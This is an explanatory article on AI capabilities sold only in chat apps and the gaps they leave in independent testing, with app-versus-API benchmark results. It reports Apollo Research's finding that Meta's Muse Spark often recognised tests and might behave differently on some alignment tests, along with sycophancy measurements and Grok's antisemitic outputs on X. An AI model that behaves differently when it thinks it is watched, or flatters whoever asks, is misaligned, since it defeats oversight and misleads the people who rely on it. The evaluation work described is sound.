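# AI capabilities released only in consumer apps, and the gap they leave in independent evaluation

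## What is the difference between testing a model and testing the app people use?

An AI model is a large trained program that takes in text, images or sound and produces an answer. Most people use one through an app or website such as ChatGPT (from OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic), Gemini (Google) or Grok (xAI, Elon Musk's AI company). The company's software sends their message to a model and returns the reply. Software developers can instead use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own programs send requests to a model and receive its answers.

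Most outside researchers use the API too, because it accepts thousands of prompts overnight and so suits their work far better than a chat window. That work is independent evaluation, meaning testing by people who neither work for the developer nor need its approval to publish. But some models and features are app-only capabilities, which reach the public only in an app, with no public API at the time. Even where an API exists, the app adds software around the model that API requests don't go through. What a tester measures depends on the access surface, the route by which they reach the system. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish "models", which the API exposes, from "systems", the consumer products that companies build from them.

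### One message through a chat app

Suppose someone asks a chat app, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" The question and the model's reply pass through the product layers, which are everything between the user and the model: system prompt, router, memory, search, tools and filters. Wang and colleagues divide the path into nine stages, some of which outsiders can't see, such as how the company's servers queue and batch requests.

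In the app, a user's account records which plan the person pays for. It may also hold custom instructions, old conversations and a stored memory, which might include a remark about kidney disease from three months ago. The company may also have put the account into one arm of an A/B test, in which different users get different versions of the product. All of this is in place before the model processes the question, and any of it can change the answer.

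The router comes next. It is software that decides which model or setting answers a request. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes one that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit instructions such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as users switching models by hand, and smaller "mini" models handled requests once a user hit the usage limit. The ibuprofen question could therefore go to one model in the morning and a weaker one that evening. It is unclear whether earlier products did the same, and Fortune (2025) noted that outsiders cannot rule out a router behind GPT-4.

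OpenAI has since scaled back some of this. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in March 2026 that automatic switching had moved into a settings menu, and that on the Plus and Pro plans a hard question no longer triggers a higher thinking level. However, OpenAI says ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety". This exception is a problem for evaluators because the sensitive prompts in a safety test are presumably the most likely to trigger a switch.

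The app then adds a system prompt, hidden instructions that the company places before the user's message. xAI publishes prompts for its Grok assistant and for its bot on the social network X. Anthropic publishes only some of its prompts. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the public text for each current model is one version, which the company uses in some chats with web search turned off. Chats with search turned on get other versions, which are private. Anthropic also states that its updates to the app's prompt do not apply to the Claude API.

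Once the instructions are in place, the app may also search the web, run code or open a file, so its answer about ibuprofen may depend partly on which web page it finds. Users cannot always prevent this. When Wang and colleagues tested Gemini, they found no way to turn off web search and had to begin every prompt by asking it not to search.

The model then generates an answer, using the company's settings for randomness and reasoning effort. Companies generally do not disclose which exact version of a model produced a given reply in the app. Output filters may block or alter the text before the app displays it, converting raw characters into headings, links and citations.

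The way an app displays a model's output usually doesn't matter to a tester, but sometimes it does. In July 2025, an anonymous subscriber to Grok 4 Heavy, a version of Grok 4 that works longer on each question, asked for its system prompt and was refused. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison first took this for deliberate secrecy. An update to the post suggested that the app had merely failed to render the tags in the prompt. A second update said that a prompt extracted by another user might be the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, which Heavy had found by searching. Willison concluded that nobody could tell for sure from outside.

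An ordinary API call skips most of this route.

| Step in the app | What happens in an ordinary API call |
|---|---|
| Account and stored memory | Skipped; the model receives only what the caller writes into the request |
| Router | Skipped; the caller names the model |
| System prompt | Absent unless the caller writes one |
| Search and tools | Off unless the caller asks for them |
| Model | Runs, in the closest version the company documents, often with adjustable settings |
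| Output filters | The app's own filters drop out; others may remain |
| Display | Skipped; the answer arrives as raw text |

A developer can recreate some of the layers by writing a system prompt, switching on search or pasting in a made-up memory, but nobody outside the company can recreate a layer whose contents are secret. When Wang and colleagues tried to imitate the apps through API settings, they did not reliably reproduce the apps' behaviour.

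### Who tests from outside, and why they choose the API

The outsiders include academics, such as Wang and colleagues at Stanford. A Princeton team and an independent developer wrote *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026). Non-profit organisations test models for dangerous abilities, as do government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which often get access through agreements with the developers. Journalists and bloggers more often use the app itself, and ordinary users sometimes make the discovery. According to PolitiFact, people on X noticed in February 2025 that someone had manipulated Grok's answers about spreaders of misinformation so that it would not name Musk.

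The number of questions alone makes full benchmarks almost impractical to run on chat apps. Wang and colleagues started from six general-knowledge and reasoning tests containing 28,659 questions. To respect the companies' limits and avoid setting off bot detection, they sent the chat apps no more than 150 queries in any three hours. At that pace, one pass through the full set would take about 24 days, running continuously. They instead used a condensed set of 858 questions, which takes about 17 hours at the same pace.

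Evaluators also need to ask each question more than once, because a model can answer it correctly one day and wrongly the next. The Stanford team asked every question five times. Repeated tests are of little use unless the conditions stay the same, and the API's second advantage is that callers can often control those conditions. They can choose a dated version of the model, fix the randomness and reasoning effort, and start every request without any history. Kirgis and colleagues add that API testing separates the model's behaviour from noise that the chat interface may introduce.

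Testing the app also takes more labour. SpiralBench, a test of whether chatbots reinforce delusions, runs 20-turn conversations through APIs, with one model playing a troubled user and another grading the replies. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test in ChatGPT, where research assistants copied each message into the chat window by hand. Running 14 scenarios on two models produced 28 conversations and 560 replies, which a script could have collected in a morning.

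These are good reasons if the question is what a model can do, but weaker ones if the question is what the person with the blood pressure tablets will read on the screen. People hold their conversations in the chat interface, which, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, can contain moderation filters and special rules that greatly change the output.

### Four cases

The gap between app and API takes four forms, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

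The model itself may be available only in an app, so every test has to go through the product. In a milder case, the model has an API but one of its modes or features doesn't, so an evaluator can test the model at length through the API without ever seeing the new part. The distinction depends partly on naming. Grok 4 Heavy could be called either an app-only model or an app-only mode of Grok 4. When Willison wrote about it, xAI sold it only in a $300-a-month plan, but it worked by running several copies of Grok in parallel and comparing their answers, and Grok 4 had an API.

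A form of input or output, such as live speech, may also be available only in the app. In September 2026 OpenAI described ChatGPT Voice as running on a speech model, GPT-Live-1, that can call on GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra for searches and harder questions. Someone who types the same words to GPT-6 Astra learns about that background model, but not about tone, interruptions, or which questions GPT-Live-1 answers without help.

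Finally, the app may behave differently from the API even when all its models and features are available through both. This case is the easiest to overlook because nothing appears to be missing.

### Grok on X, July 2025

The best-known example comes from X, where users can summon a bot by writing "@grok" in a post. On 8 July 2025 the bot praised Adolf Hitler, repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories and called itself "MechaHitler", sometimes without being prompted to. xAI froze the bot's account that day, but users could still talk to Grok in a private tab, according to Hadas Gold's CNN report *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*. xAI gave an explanation four days later.

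In its statement, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, xAI blamed "an update to an upstream code path for @grok", made at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July and live for 16 hours. The update had added "deprecated instructions", which should no longer have been in use. Using ablation, which means removing parts to see whether the behaviour changes, xAI's staff traced the problem to three of these instructions. One told the bot to say things as they are and not to fear offending politically correct people. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and stay engaging. According to xAI, these instructions led the bot to adopt the extremism of whatever thread it was replying to.

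xAI called the fault independent of the underlying language model, and stated that no other service relying on its models was affected. If that is right, an evaluator who had run a test for antisemitism through xAI's API during those 16 hours would have found nothing wrong.

A researcher who rebuilt the bot from xAI's published prompts would not have reproduced the fault either. Press reports, including The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, gave the cause as a faulty system prompt, but xAI's statement describes code that appended instructions. Willison searched the history of the published prompts for the line about political correctness and did not find it.

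There is reason to doubt that the layers around the model fully explain the episode. A company has an interest in blaming something it can quickly delete. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist whom AP News consulted for *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* (2025) while the posts were still being removed, thought a fix would probably require retraining. According to Maginative, Musk complained on 12 July of "garbage coming in at the foundation model level", which is hard to reconcile with his company's statement of the same day. PolitiFact attributed the episode to both training material and instructions.

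That last reading seems the most plausible. An instruction to match the tone of a thread can only draw out what training has left in the model, and another model given the same three lines might only have been rude. Running the bot with and without the instructions, then giving the same instructions to a different model, would settle the question, but only xAI could do that on the real system. After the statement came out, anyone could paste the lines in front of an API prompt, but by then xAI had removed the code that fed them to the bot. Even on the sceptical view, the instructions did part of the damage, and an API test could not have detected that part.

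### Slow, small and legally uncertain

Apps can still be tested. Anyone with an account can type questions into an app and record the answers, and software can do the same through a web browser. Wang and colleagues tested seven systems this way between March and May 2026, using eleven subscription accounts.

Companies restrict automated collection, the faster method. OpenAI says its terms prohibit "automatically or programmatically extracting data" from ChatGPT and sharing an account's login details, and its safeguards can temporarily restrict an account. Wang and colleagues warn that terms of service may bar browser automation even for research, and that others who repeat their audit may face legal obstacles. Copying conversations by hand avoids these limits on automation but produces small samples, such as the 28 conversations from Princeton.

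Small samples taken slowly are a poor way to catch short-lived faults. At the Stanford team's pace, a tester could have sent 800 prompts in the 16 hours that the faulty Grok code was live, but only if they had happened to be testing the bot that night.

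## Which capabilities reached the public without an API, and why?

Outsiders depend on these slow methods until a capability reaches the API. OpenAI's public *Changelog* (2026) lists what developers can call through the API, and its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list what people can use in the app. Together with Meta's and Google's releases, these two logs give a fair picture of the delays since early 2025.

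| Capability | Company | App launch | Public API | Lag | Who had it in the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 24 April 2026 | 1 day | ChatGPT subscribers |
| Sora 2 (video) | OpenAI | End of September 2025 | 6 October 2025 | About a week | Invited users at first |
| GPT-4o image generation | OpenAI | March 2025 | 23 April 2025 | About a month | ChatGPT users |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 6 October 2025 | 60 days | Mainly Pro subscribers |
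| GPT-Live-1 (voice) | OpenAI | 8 July 2026 | 10 September 2026 | 64 days | Part of the 150 million who speak to ChatGPT each week |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 8 April 2026 | 8 July 2026, in a newer version | 3 months | Hundreds of millions |
| Deep research | OpenAI | Early 2025 | 24 June 2025 | 4 to 5 months | Paying subscribers at first |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Google | 2025 | None at first | Unclear | Google subscribers |
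| ChatGPT agent | OpenAI | July 2025 | None announced | Open | Paying subscribers |
| ChatGPT Health | OpenAI | 23 July 2026 | None announced | Open | Adults in the US |
| Dots | OpenAI | 29 September 2026 | None announced | Open | Pro subscribers; Plus from 2 December |
| Muse Wonder Full | Meta | By 10 November 2026 | None | Open | Subscribers to two Muse Code plans |
| ChatGPT Wallet | OpenAI | 13 November 2026 | None announced | Open | Pro subscribers in the US at first |

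Deep research is a mode in which the model reads many web pages and writes a report. Deep Think and GPT-5 Pro use extra computation on hard questions. Dots are agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user over hours or days and can act in the accounts the user connects. The capabilities in the upper rows got an API late. Most of those in the lower rows still have none, and for some of these it is hard to say what an API would consist of.

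### Delays that ended

OpenAI's delay between releasing its main text models in ChatGPT and in the API has almost disappeared. GPT-5 reached both on the same day in August 2025, though GPT-5 Pro reached the API 60 days later. GPT-5.5 Pro entered the API on 24 April 2026, one day after OpenAI brought GPT-5.5 to ChatGPT. The delay for image generation has also shrunk. Developers waited about a month for GPT-4o's image generator in 2025, but they got GPT Image 2 on the same day in April 2026 that OpenAI presented ChatGPT Images 2.0.

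OpenAI also gives API callers a model label, "chat-latest", that points to whatever model ChatGPT is using for Plus and Pro subscribers, so testers can reach the app's model without using the app. But OpenAI pointed the label at new versions on 28 May, 24 June and 6 August 2026, so a tester who used it in May could not repeat the same test in July. OpenAI recommends other models to developers building products.

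Speech has been slower to reach developers. They have been able to build spoken conversations since October 2024, when OpenAI published *Introducing the Realtime API*. On 8 July 2026, ChatGPT switched to a different kind of voice model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes a model that listens and speaks at the same time, deciding many times a second whether to talk, wait or interrupt. OpenAI promised an API "soon" and released it 64 days later with *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026).

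Some businesses had the model earlier. Speak, a language-teaching company, had already compared it with older voice systems and found that it interrupted learners almost 80% less. That comparison has little bearing on how the model treats a caller in distress. OpenAI did its own tests on self-harm, psychosis and mania, and emotional reliance, and reported results comparable to or better than the previous voice mode's in "nearly all" areas. Outsiders could not check those results at scale until September.

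Even then, developers received only part of ChatGPT Voice. They choose their own background model for harder questions and write their own instructions, while OpenAI makes those choices in ChatGPT. OpenAI has also added safeguards to ChatGPT that can steer a reply or end a risky conversation while the model is speaking. The API announcement does not mention these safeguards. On 15 October, five weeks after the API opened, ChatGPT moved to GPT-Live-1.1. The release note for that version mentions only ChatGPT, so developers may again lack access to the model used in the app.

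To test Google's Deep Think, the research group Epoch AI had to run its mathematics problems through the Gemini app by hand "since no API is available", as it explains in *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*.

### Muse Spark and Muse Wonder

Outsiders' access to Meta's models worsened before it improved. The company had released its earlier models, the Llama series, as open weights, so anyone could download them for free, run and modify them on their own machines, and test them without an API or Meta's permission.

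Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new Meta Superintelligence Labs, on 8 April 2026. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the model ran the Meta AI assistant in the company's own app and on its website, and was due to reach WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and Meta's smart glasses within weeks. Meta offered developers no public API, but promised a "private preview" for selected partners. Kahn judged this more closed than the paid models of Meta's rivals, which sell access to anyone.

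Meta published benchmark scores with the launch. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level reasoning, Muse Spark scored 89.5%, slightly below the leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which scored between 92.7% and 94.3%. On HealthBench Hard, a test of answers about health, it scored 42.8%, higher than all three. Kahn treated the figures as provisional until independent experts had confirmed them. That caution was reasonable, because a year earlier Meta had published inflated scores for Llama 4. It later admitted that it had obtained them with unreleased versions tuned for particular tasks, while the public version did worse.

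With Llama 4, people could at least download the public version and compare, but in April 2026 they could not. Anyone who doubted the health score, on which Meta claimed to lead, had to become a partner or put the questions to the Meta AI app. The app's answers would have reflected both the model and whatever Meta had added around it.

One outside group, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, examined Muse Spark before launch. It found that the model recognised tests more often than any other model it had observed, and frequently described test scenarios as "alignment traps". Meta followed up and found early evidence that this awareness might change the model's behaviour on a small subset of alignment tests, but concluded that this was "not a blocking concern for release". The closed API is a bigger problem if a model sometimes behaves differently when it recognises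 a test, because observations of ordinary use become more valuable, and ordinary use was taking place in Meta's apps.

Three months later, on 8 July, Meta opened a public preview of the API, and any developer in the US could sign up without applying. However, *Build with Muse Spark, now available on Meta Model API* (de Paola, Treacy and Walters, 2026), the guide released with the preview, covers Muse Spark 1.1, which it describes as a "step-change" over the April model in coding, agent work and the understanding of images, audio and video. The guide gives no way to call the April version and doesn't mention the "contemplating" mode that Kahn had described at the launch, in which the model splits a task among several copies of itself. Developers could set the model's reasoning effort, which may or may not be equivalent to that mode.

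The table's figure of three months therefore understates Meta's delay. It measures the wait until a model called Muse Spark was available through a public API, but the model that answered people's questions in April may never have been.

Meta later advertised "expanded global access" to the preview. *Muse Wonder, Muse Spark, and Muse Ember* (Guinness, 2026) reports that by 10 November, Spark 1.3 was available through the API as well as in the Meta AI assistant and Muse, Meta's personal agent app. For Spark, at least, testers and users could now access a model with the same version number.

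By then Meta had a stronger model, in two versions. Developers can buy Muse Wonder through the API at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The more capable version, Muse Wonder Full, runs only in Muse Code, Meta's tool for programmers, on plans that Guinness lists at $50 and $200. The source for this restriction is a guide on the blog of Zapier, a software company, rather than a document from Meta, but its price list explicitly marks Wonder Full as "Not available via API".

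Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, was able to rank Wonder Full even though it has no API. On the firm's index of coding agents, Muse Code with Wonder Full tied with Anthropic's Claude Code running Sonnet 5.5, and ordinary Wonder scored a few points lower. Muse Code runs in a terminal, where software can type the commands, so it was presumably much easier to test than a phone app. But the score measures the model and the coding tool together. Meta says Wonder has the company's strongest safeguards yet against biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber misuse. Outsiders can check that claim for Wonder Full, the more capable version, only through Muse Code, without knowing whether a refusal comes from the model or the software around it.

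DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the Chinese companies that Guinness names as Meta's competition, publish open models, so testers can run them without an API. But the weights do not include a chat app's search, filters or hidden instructions.

### Features with no API at all

ChatGPT's release notes for the second half of 2026 list several features that need an account, and none of those entries mentions an API. In July OpenAI introduced Health, which lets people connect their medical records and Apple Health data. In August it extended its Work agent to websites where the user is signed in, and added Computer History, which records what subscribers do in selected Mac apps if they turn it on. In September it added credit scores and dots. Dots began exchanging text messages with their owners in October and became able to pay for things through Wallet in November.

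Release notes exist to announce app features, so a long list of such features proves little by itself. It is more informative when compared with the release record for models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 reached the API within a day of their launch in ChatGPT, while ChatGPT agent, introduced in July 2025, still had no entry in the API changelog more than a year later. So at OpenAI, the delays between app and API release are mostly shrinking, but the number of features without an API is growing.

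The other large companies seem to be heading the same way. Guinness reports that Meta's Muse agent, which gives each user their own cloud computer, topped the iPhone and Android download charts in November. SpaceX, which absorbed xAI earlier in 2026, runs a counterpart called Grok Bot, which had 800,000 paid weekly users by November, according to Osmonbekov's *Grok Bot is growing fast* (2026). Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, and the animated companions in the Grok app are also parts of finished products.

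The features also work together. Since 19 November, a dot has been able to use the medical records in Health to remind its owner about preventive care. Testing the model, the records and the agent separately would not show how well these reminders work.

Developers can buy many of the components. OpenAI's API already had a tool for operating a computer before it added connections to Google apps and Dropbox in August 2025. OpenAI (2026) has also released a public beta of an Agents API, in which the company runs the agent and lets its work continue across sessions. Developers can also give their own agents a rough equivalent of ChatGPT's memory and choose when and where those agents store memories. With enough effort, a researcher could build something that resembles a dot. Testing it would be a replica audit, a test of a copy of the product. The audit's value would depend on how closely the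 copy matched instructions and settings that OpenAI does not publish.

Companies retire some products before outsiders have had much time with them. OpenAI introduced Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in, on 21 October 2025. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* reported the browser's retirement in July 2026, less than nine months later.

### The companies' reasons

OpenAI gave a safety reason for the longest completed delay in the table. In early 2025 it kept the deep research model out of its API, citing the risk of persuasion, or that people might use the model to change what others believe or do. This risk is greater with an API because a program could order thousands of reports, each written for a different reader, while someone using the app orders one at a time.

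On 24 June 2025 OpenAI released two deep research models to developers. In the changelog entry, it recommended them for analysis and research but didn't explain why the risk of persuasion no longer prevented an API release. Outsiders cannot tell from that entry whether OpenAI had found the risk to be small or had decided to accept it.

The policy also did not protect ChatGPT subscribers, who used deep research throughout those months and were exposed to any unusual persuasiveness the model had. The researchers best placed to measure that effect had no practical way to collect enough reports.

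In August 2026, OpenAI described Daybreak Red, a program through which security specialists can apply for access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model trained for work such as testing whether an attack on a computer system succeeds. If OpenAI can vet customers for that model, it could probably have vetted a few research groups for API access to deep research. The comparison isn't perfect, because vetting takes staff and security customers pay for it, but it weakens the argument that safety requires withholding API access from everyone.

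Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that the company limited the launch of dots because the feature needed a lot of computing and because a limited release would help the company learn how people used it. Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer business, called agents like dots "compute-heavy" in Forlini (2026), *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'*, and said that a wider release would need a breakthrough in efficiency.

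The savings came quickly, and OpenAI credits them to new models that need fewer tokens and to a system that sends easier tasks to cheaper models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). OpenAI says one of the new models, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks. On 2 December, it opened dots to the $20-a-month Plus plan worldwide, and to Europe (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*).

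This record suggests that companies started with expensive plans partly because of cost, but cost does not explain the missing API. Subscribers pay a flat fee, so a heavy user can cost the company more than they pay, which seems to be what Elon Musk meant when he called Grok Bot's costs unsustainably high relative to its revenue. API customers pay for what they use, and OpenAI sells GPT-5 Pro by the token even though it is designed to use more computing. A chip shortage would be a better explanation, since raising prices does not immediately produce more chips. But when OpenAI freed up some computing, it used it to bring dots to more subscribers and did not announce an API for them.

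Companies may also withhold an API because they fear copying. A rival can send a model a great many questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation, and an API makes that much faster. The evidence that this fear kept any of these releases out of an API is circumstantial. Meta keeps Wonder Full out of its API. According to Guinness, the company used Wonder Full to help train Muse Ember, its smallest model, so it could presumably help train a competitor's model too. But Muse Code subscribers can save what it writes, so the restriction slows copying without preventing it. The restriction also slows evaluators, who need large numbers of answers too.

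A simpler explanation for Wonder Full is that Meta wants to sell subscriptions to Muse Code. Similarly, among OpenAI's Pro plans, only the $500-a-month one includes the fastest service for GPT-6 Astra. Keeping the best version for one's own product is ordinary business, so neither company has to cite safety or cost to justify it.

The same motive can lead a company to open an API. De Paola and colleagues report that developers wanted to build with Muse Spark, a response they describe as "immediate and consistent". Three months later Meta was selling it to them. Of all the reasons, this one fits the table best. Models that developers want to buy tend to reach the API sooner or later, and the delays get shorter as companies compete for those customers. There is little reason to expect the same for ChatGPT Health, because few developers want to buy a health dashboard containing someone else's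 blood tests, and evaluators are too small a market to change that.

The last reason, that some features make sense only inside an account, is partly right. Health answers questions from a person's own records, and Wallet requires the account holder to approve each purchase with a face or fingerprint. A bare API call has no patient or card holder. This explains why OpenAI has no such API on general sale, but it doesn't rule out access for testers. Payment companies routinely give developers a practice environment with fake cards. OpenAI could create a test account with an invented patient and let approved researchers query it through code. The obstacle is the work involved, and perhaps OpenAI's reluctance to invite independent test results.

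### Does a short delay matter?

There is a reasonable case that the gap in independent evaluation doesn't matter. Companies test their products before launch, sometimes with outside help, as Meta did with Apollo. Many capabilities go first to a small group of paying enthusiasts, who are likely to notice and report faults, and determined outsiders can still test by hand. Opening an API on the first day also gives spammers and fraudsters access, so waiting a few weeks may prevent more harm than the missing evaluations would have.

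This case is strongest for a model like GPT-5 Pro, which few people paid for and which worked mainly on difficult questions. It is weaker when a company changes the default for everyone. OpenAI made GPT-Live the standard voice in ChatGPT on the day it launched, with a smaller version for people on the free plan. OpenAI counted more than 150 million people a week who spoke to ChatGPT, but that includes people who only dictate, so fewer talked with GPT-Live. If half that number did, they still account for almost 700 million person-weeks of use in the 64 days before the API opened. Muse Spark's delay was longer and its potential audience larger, although Meta brought the model to its apps in stages.

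ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025 (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*), so even a feature used by 1% of them would reach more than eight million people.

The delay harms users only if outsiders would have found a fault that the company missed and the company would then have fixed it, neither of which is certain. An API would not have helped with the Grok episode of July 2025, which lasted 16 hours and, by xAI's account, never affected the API. Earlier access would probably help most with faults that build up slowly and show only across many conversations, such as a voice that encourages lonely people to depend on it. OpenAI said at the launch of GPT-Live that it would monitor emotional reliance over the longer term, so it evidently did not consider its own tests conclusive.

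A delay in API access also matters more when a model is soon replaced. Muse Wonder came out six weeks after Muse Spark 1.3, and GPT-5.5 had been in ChatGPT for 77 days when OpenAI released GPT-5.6. If developers had waited as long for API access to GPT-5.5 as they did for GPT-5 Pro, outsiders would have had 17 days to test it that way before GPT-5.6 was released.

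## Do API test results predict what app users get?

GPT-5.5 reached the API a day after it reached ChatGPT, so evaluators could start testing it almost immediately. Their results apply to ChatGPT users only if the app behaves much like the API. Since 2025, five research teams have checked this by sending the same questions to both. All five found differences, but they disagree on whether the app or the API gives better answers, and some of the differences are weaker than the headlines suggest.

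### The largest comparison

Wang and colleagues paired seven chat systems with the closest API models they could find. The systems were GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking in ChatGPT; Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 in Claude; and the fast and thinking modes of Gemini 3 Flash in Gemini. Besides their six general tests, they used three that seemed more likely to depend on the product layers. BBQ tests for answers based on stereotypes, AA-Omniscience consists of expert factual questions, and AITA measures sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear.

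AITA uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each item has two versions of one story. Forum readers sided with the poster in the original, and the second version reverses the roles so that the poster is at fault. A model fails the item if it sides with the poster in both versions, because it is agreeing with whoever asks.

The team tried to remove every difference between the app and API tests except the app itself. Their software held each question until all the sessions were ready, then sent it to the apps and the APIs within seconds, so that an overnight update could not affect only one side. All requests came from one network. The accounts for each app had the same plan and settings, with memory and chat history off, and each question went into a new chat. The team switched off search and other tools wherever the apps allowed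 it. It then reduced the apps' formatted replies to plain text and graded both sets of replies with the same software. People checked 1,280 of the grades, mostly for answers the software had marked wrong, and agreed with 98.7% of them.

The scores below are averages over the seven systems and five runs. The last column compares how the systems rank in the apps with how they rank through the API. A value of 1 means the order is the same, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

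| Test | What it measures | API | App | Match between rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | 99.0% | 98.6% | 0.32 |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic problems | 98.7% | 97.0% | 0.07 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a scene continues | 94.4% | 93.5% | 0.75 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 94.7% | 93.2% | 0.11 |
| TruthfulQA | Resisting common misconceptions | 92.0% | 89.1% | 0.96 |
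| WinoGrande | Working out what a sentence refers to | 93.8% | 88.5% | 0.50 |
| BBQ | Avoiding stereotypes | 93.3% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| AA-Omniscience | Expert facts | 49.9% | 46.0% | 0.96 |
| AITA | Not siding with whoever asks | 79.1% | 67.2% | 0.50 |

After adjusting for question difficulty, the team estimates that systems scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API than in the apps (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). All seven systems scored higher through the API, by between 1.9 points (Gemini 3 Flash Thinking) and 4.6 points (GPT-5.4 Thinking). Of the 63 combinations of system and test, 42 showed a statistically significant difference, and 40 of those favoured the API. The other two were HellaSwag and BBQ, where GPT-5.3 Instant did better in ChatGPT.

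Without AITA, whose sycophancy score Wang and colleagues count as accuracy, the mean gap falls to about 2.4 points. The apps were only slightly worse than the APIs on questions with a right answer, but a good deal worse at telling people they had behaved badly. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest gap in the study, passing 72.6% of the AITA items through the API and 44.2% in the Claude app. Gemini 3 Flash Fast fell from 85.8% to 66.8%. Someone who relied on Haiku's API score would have expected much franker advice about a personal conflict than the app was likely to give.

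The other very large gap is harder to explain. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 94.0% on WinoGrande through the API and 75.0% in ChatGPT, although safety rules and a friendly tone should not matter for the test's short language puzzles. The gap also varied a lot between runs. Its standard error over five runs was 4.9 points, which implies that a typical run differed from the average by about 11 points, at least twice what chance would produce with 133 questions. No other pair had a standard error above 2.4 points. Something in ChatGPT probably changed between runs. The app may have allowed the model less reasoning on some runs, since GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off scored 85.4% through the API, which would account for almost half of the gap. The team found no significant effect of the account used, so the cause remains unknown.

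The apps were less consistent too. Test-retest agreement (how often two runs of the same question are both right or both wrong) averaged 96.9% through the API and 94.8% in the apps. Most of that 2.1-point gap comes from ChatGPT. The gap was 5.6 points for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 3.9 for GPT-5.3 Instant, but between 0.7 and 1.6 for the Claude and Gemini systems. An evaluator therefore needs more repeats in ChatGPT to reach the same precision, and each repeat takes longest there.

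Wang and colleagues compared the gap between API and app with the gap between two GPT versions, both tested through the API. GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Instant differed by 4.5 points on average, regardless of direction, while the gap between API and app for GPT-5.4 Thinking averaged 5.0. They conclude that switching between API and app can reduce performance as much as going back a model version. The result is less striking because the newer Instant model scored lower than the older one on eight of the nine tests. Excluding WinoGrande also reduces the gap between API and app from 5.0 points to 3.3.

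### When the app changes the ranking

The drop in scores from API to app varied between models, and the average match between the two rankings was only 0.52. This matters because buyers and journalists mostly use benchmarks to decide which model is better. A uniform drop of three points in every app would do little harm because it would leave the ranking unchanged. On WinoGrande, Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Haiku 4.5 through the API (92.4% to 87.3%), but Haiku was slightly ahead in the Claude app (89.0% to 88.3%). On BBQ, GPT-5.4 Thinking led GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but trailed it in ChatGPT (90.8% to 93.9%).

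Some of these changes in ranking have little to do with apps. On GSM8K, where the two rankings were almost unrelated, all seven API scores lay within 1.2 points of each other, or about three questions out of 237. Systems that close might well change places if the team repeated the API test. On AA-Omniscience, where scores ran from about 12% to 63%, the two rankings were nearly identical. An API leaderboard probably predicts the order of two systems in the app well when one is far ahead, but poorly when they are two points apart, as the best models more often are.

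### Trying to turn the API into the app

The gap would hardly matter if outsiders could recreate the app's behaviour by adjusting the API. Wang and colleagues tried this in two ways. They first put system prompts before the same API requests, using texts that have circulated publicly for five of the seven systems. This made the API almost as inconsistent as the apps, with test-retest agreement falling from 97.2% to 95.4%, compared with 94.8% in the apps.

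The prompts did not bring the scores closer together. The team reported that the average size of the gap, regardless of direction, went from 6.5 points to 6.4. Averaging the 45 individual gaps in the paper's appendix gives smaller figures, about 3.8 before and 4.2 after, but the conclusion is the same.

These averages hide large changes in opposite directions. The system prompt lowered GPT-5.4 Thinking's AITA score from 84.8% to 73.4%, close to the 75.6% it scored in ChatGPT, so the prompt may be the main reason the model is more sycophantic there. Claude Opus 4.6's prompt raised its AITA score from 79.2% to 88.0%, further from the 68.1% it scored in the Claude app. The oddest result was on HellaSwag, where the prompt lowered GPT-5.3 Instant's score from 88.3% to 63.0%, although the model scored 91.3% in ChatGPT.

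The team warns that the copied system prompts may be incomplete or out of date, and a copy whose results miss by 28 points was presumably missing something important. The experiment is good evidence that system prompts matter and that outsiders do not have the right ones, but weaker evidence that the real prompts could not explain the gap.

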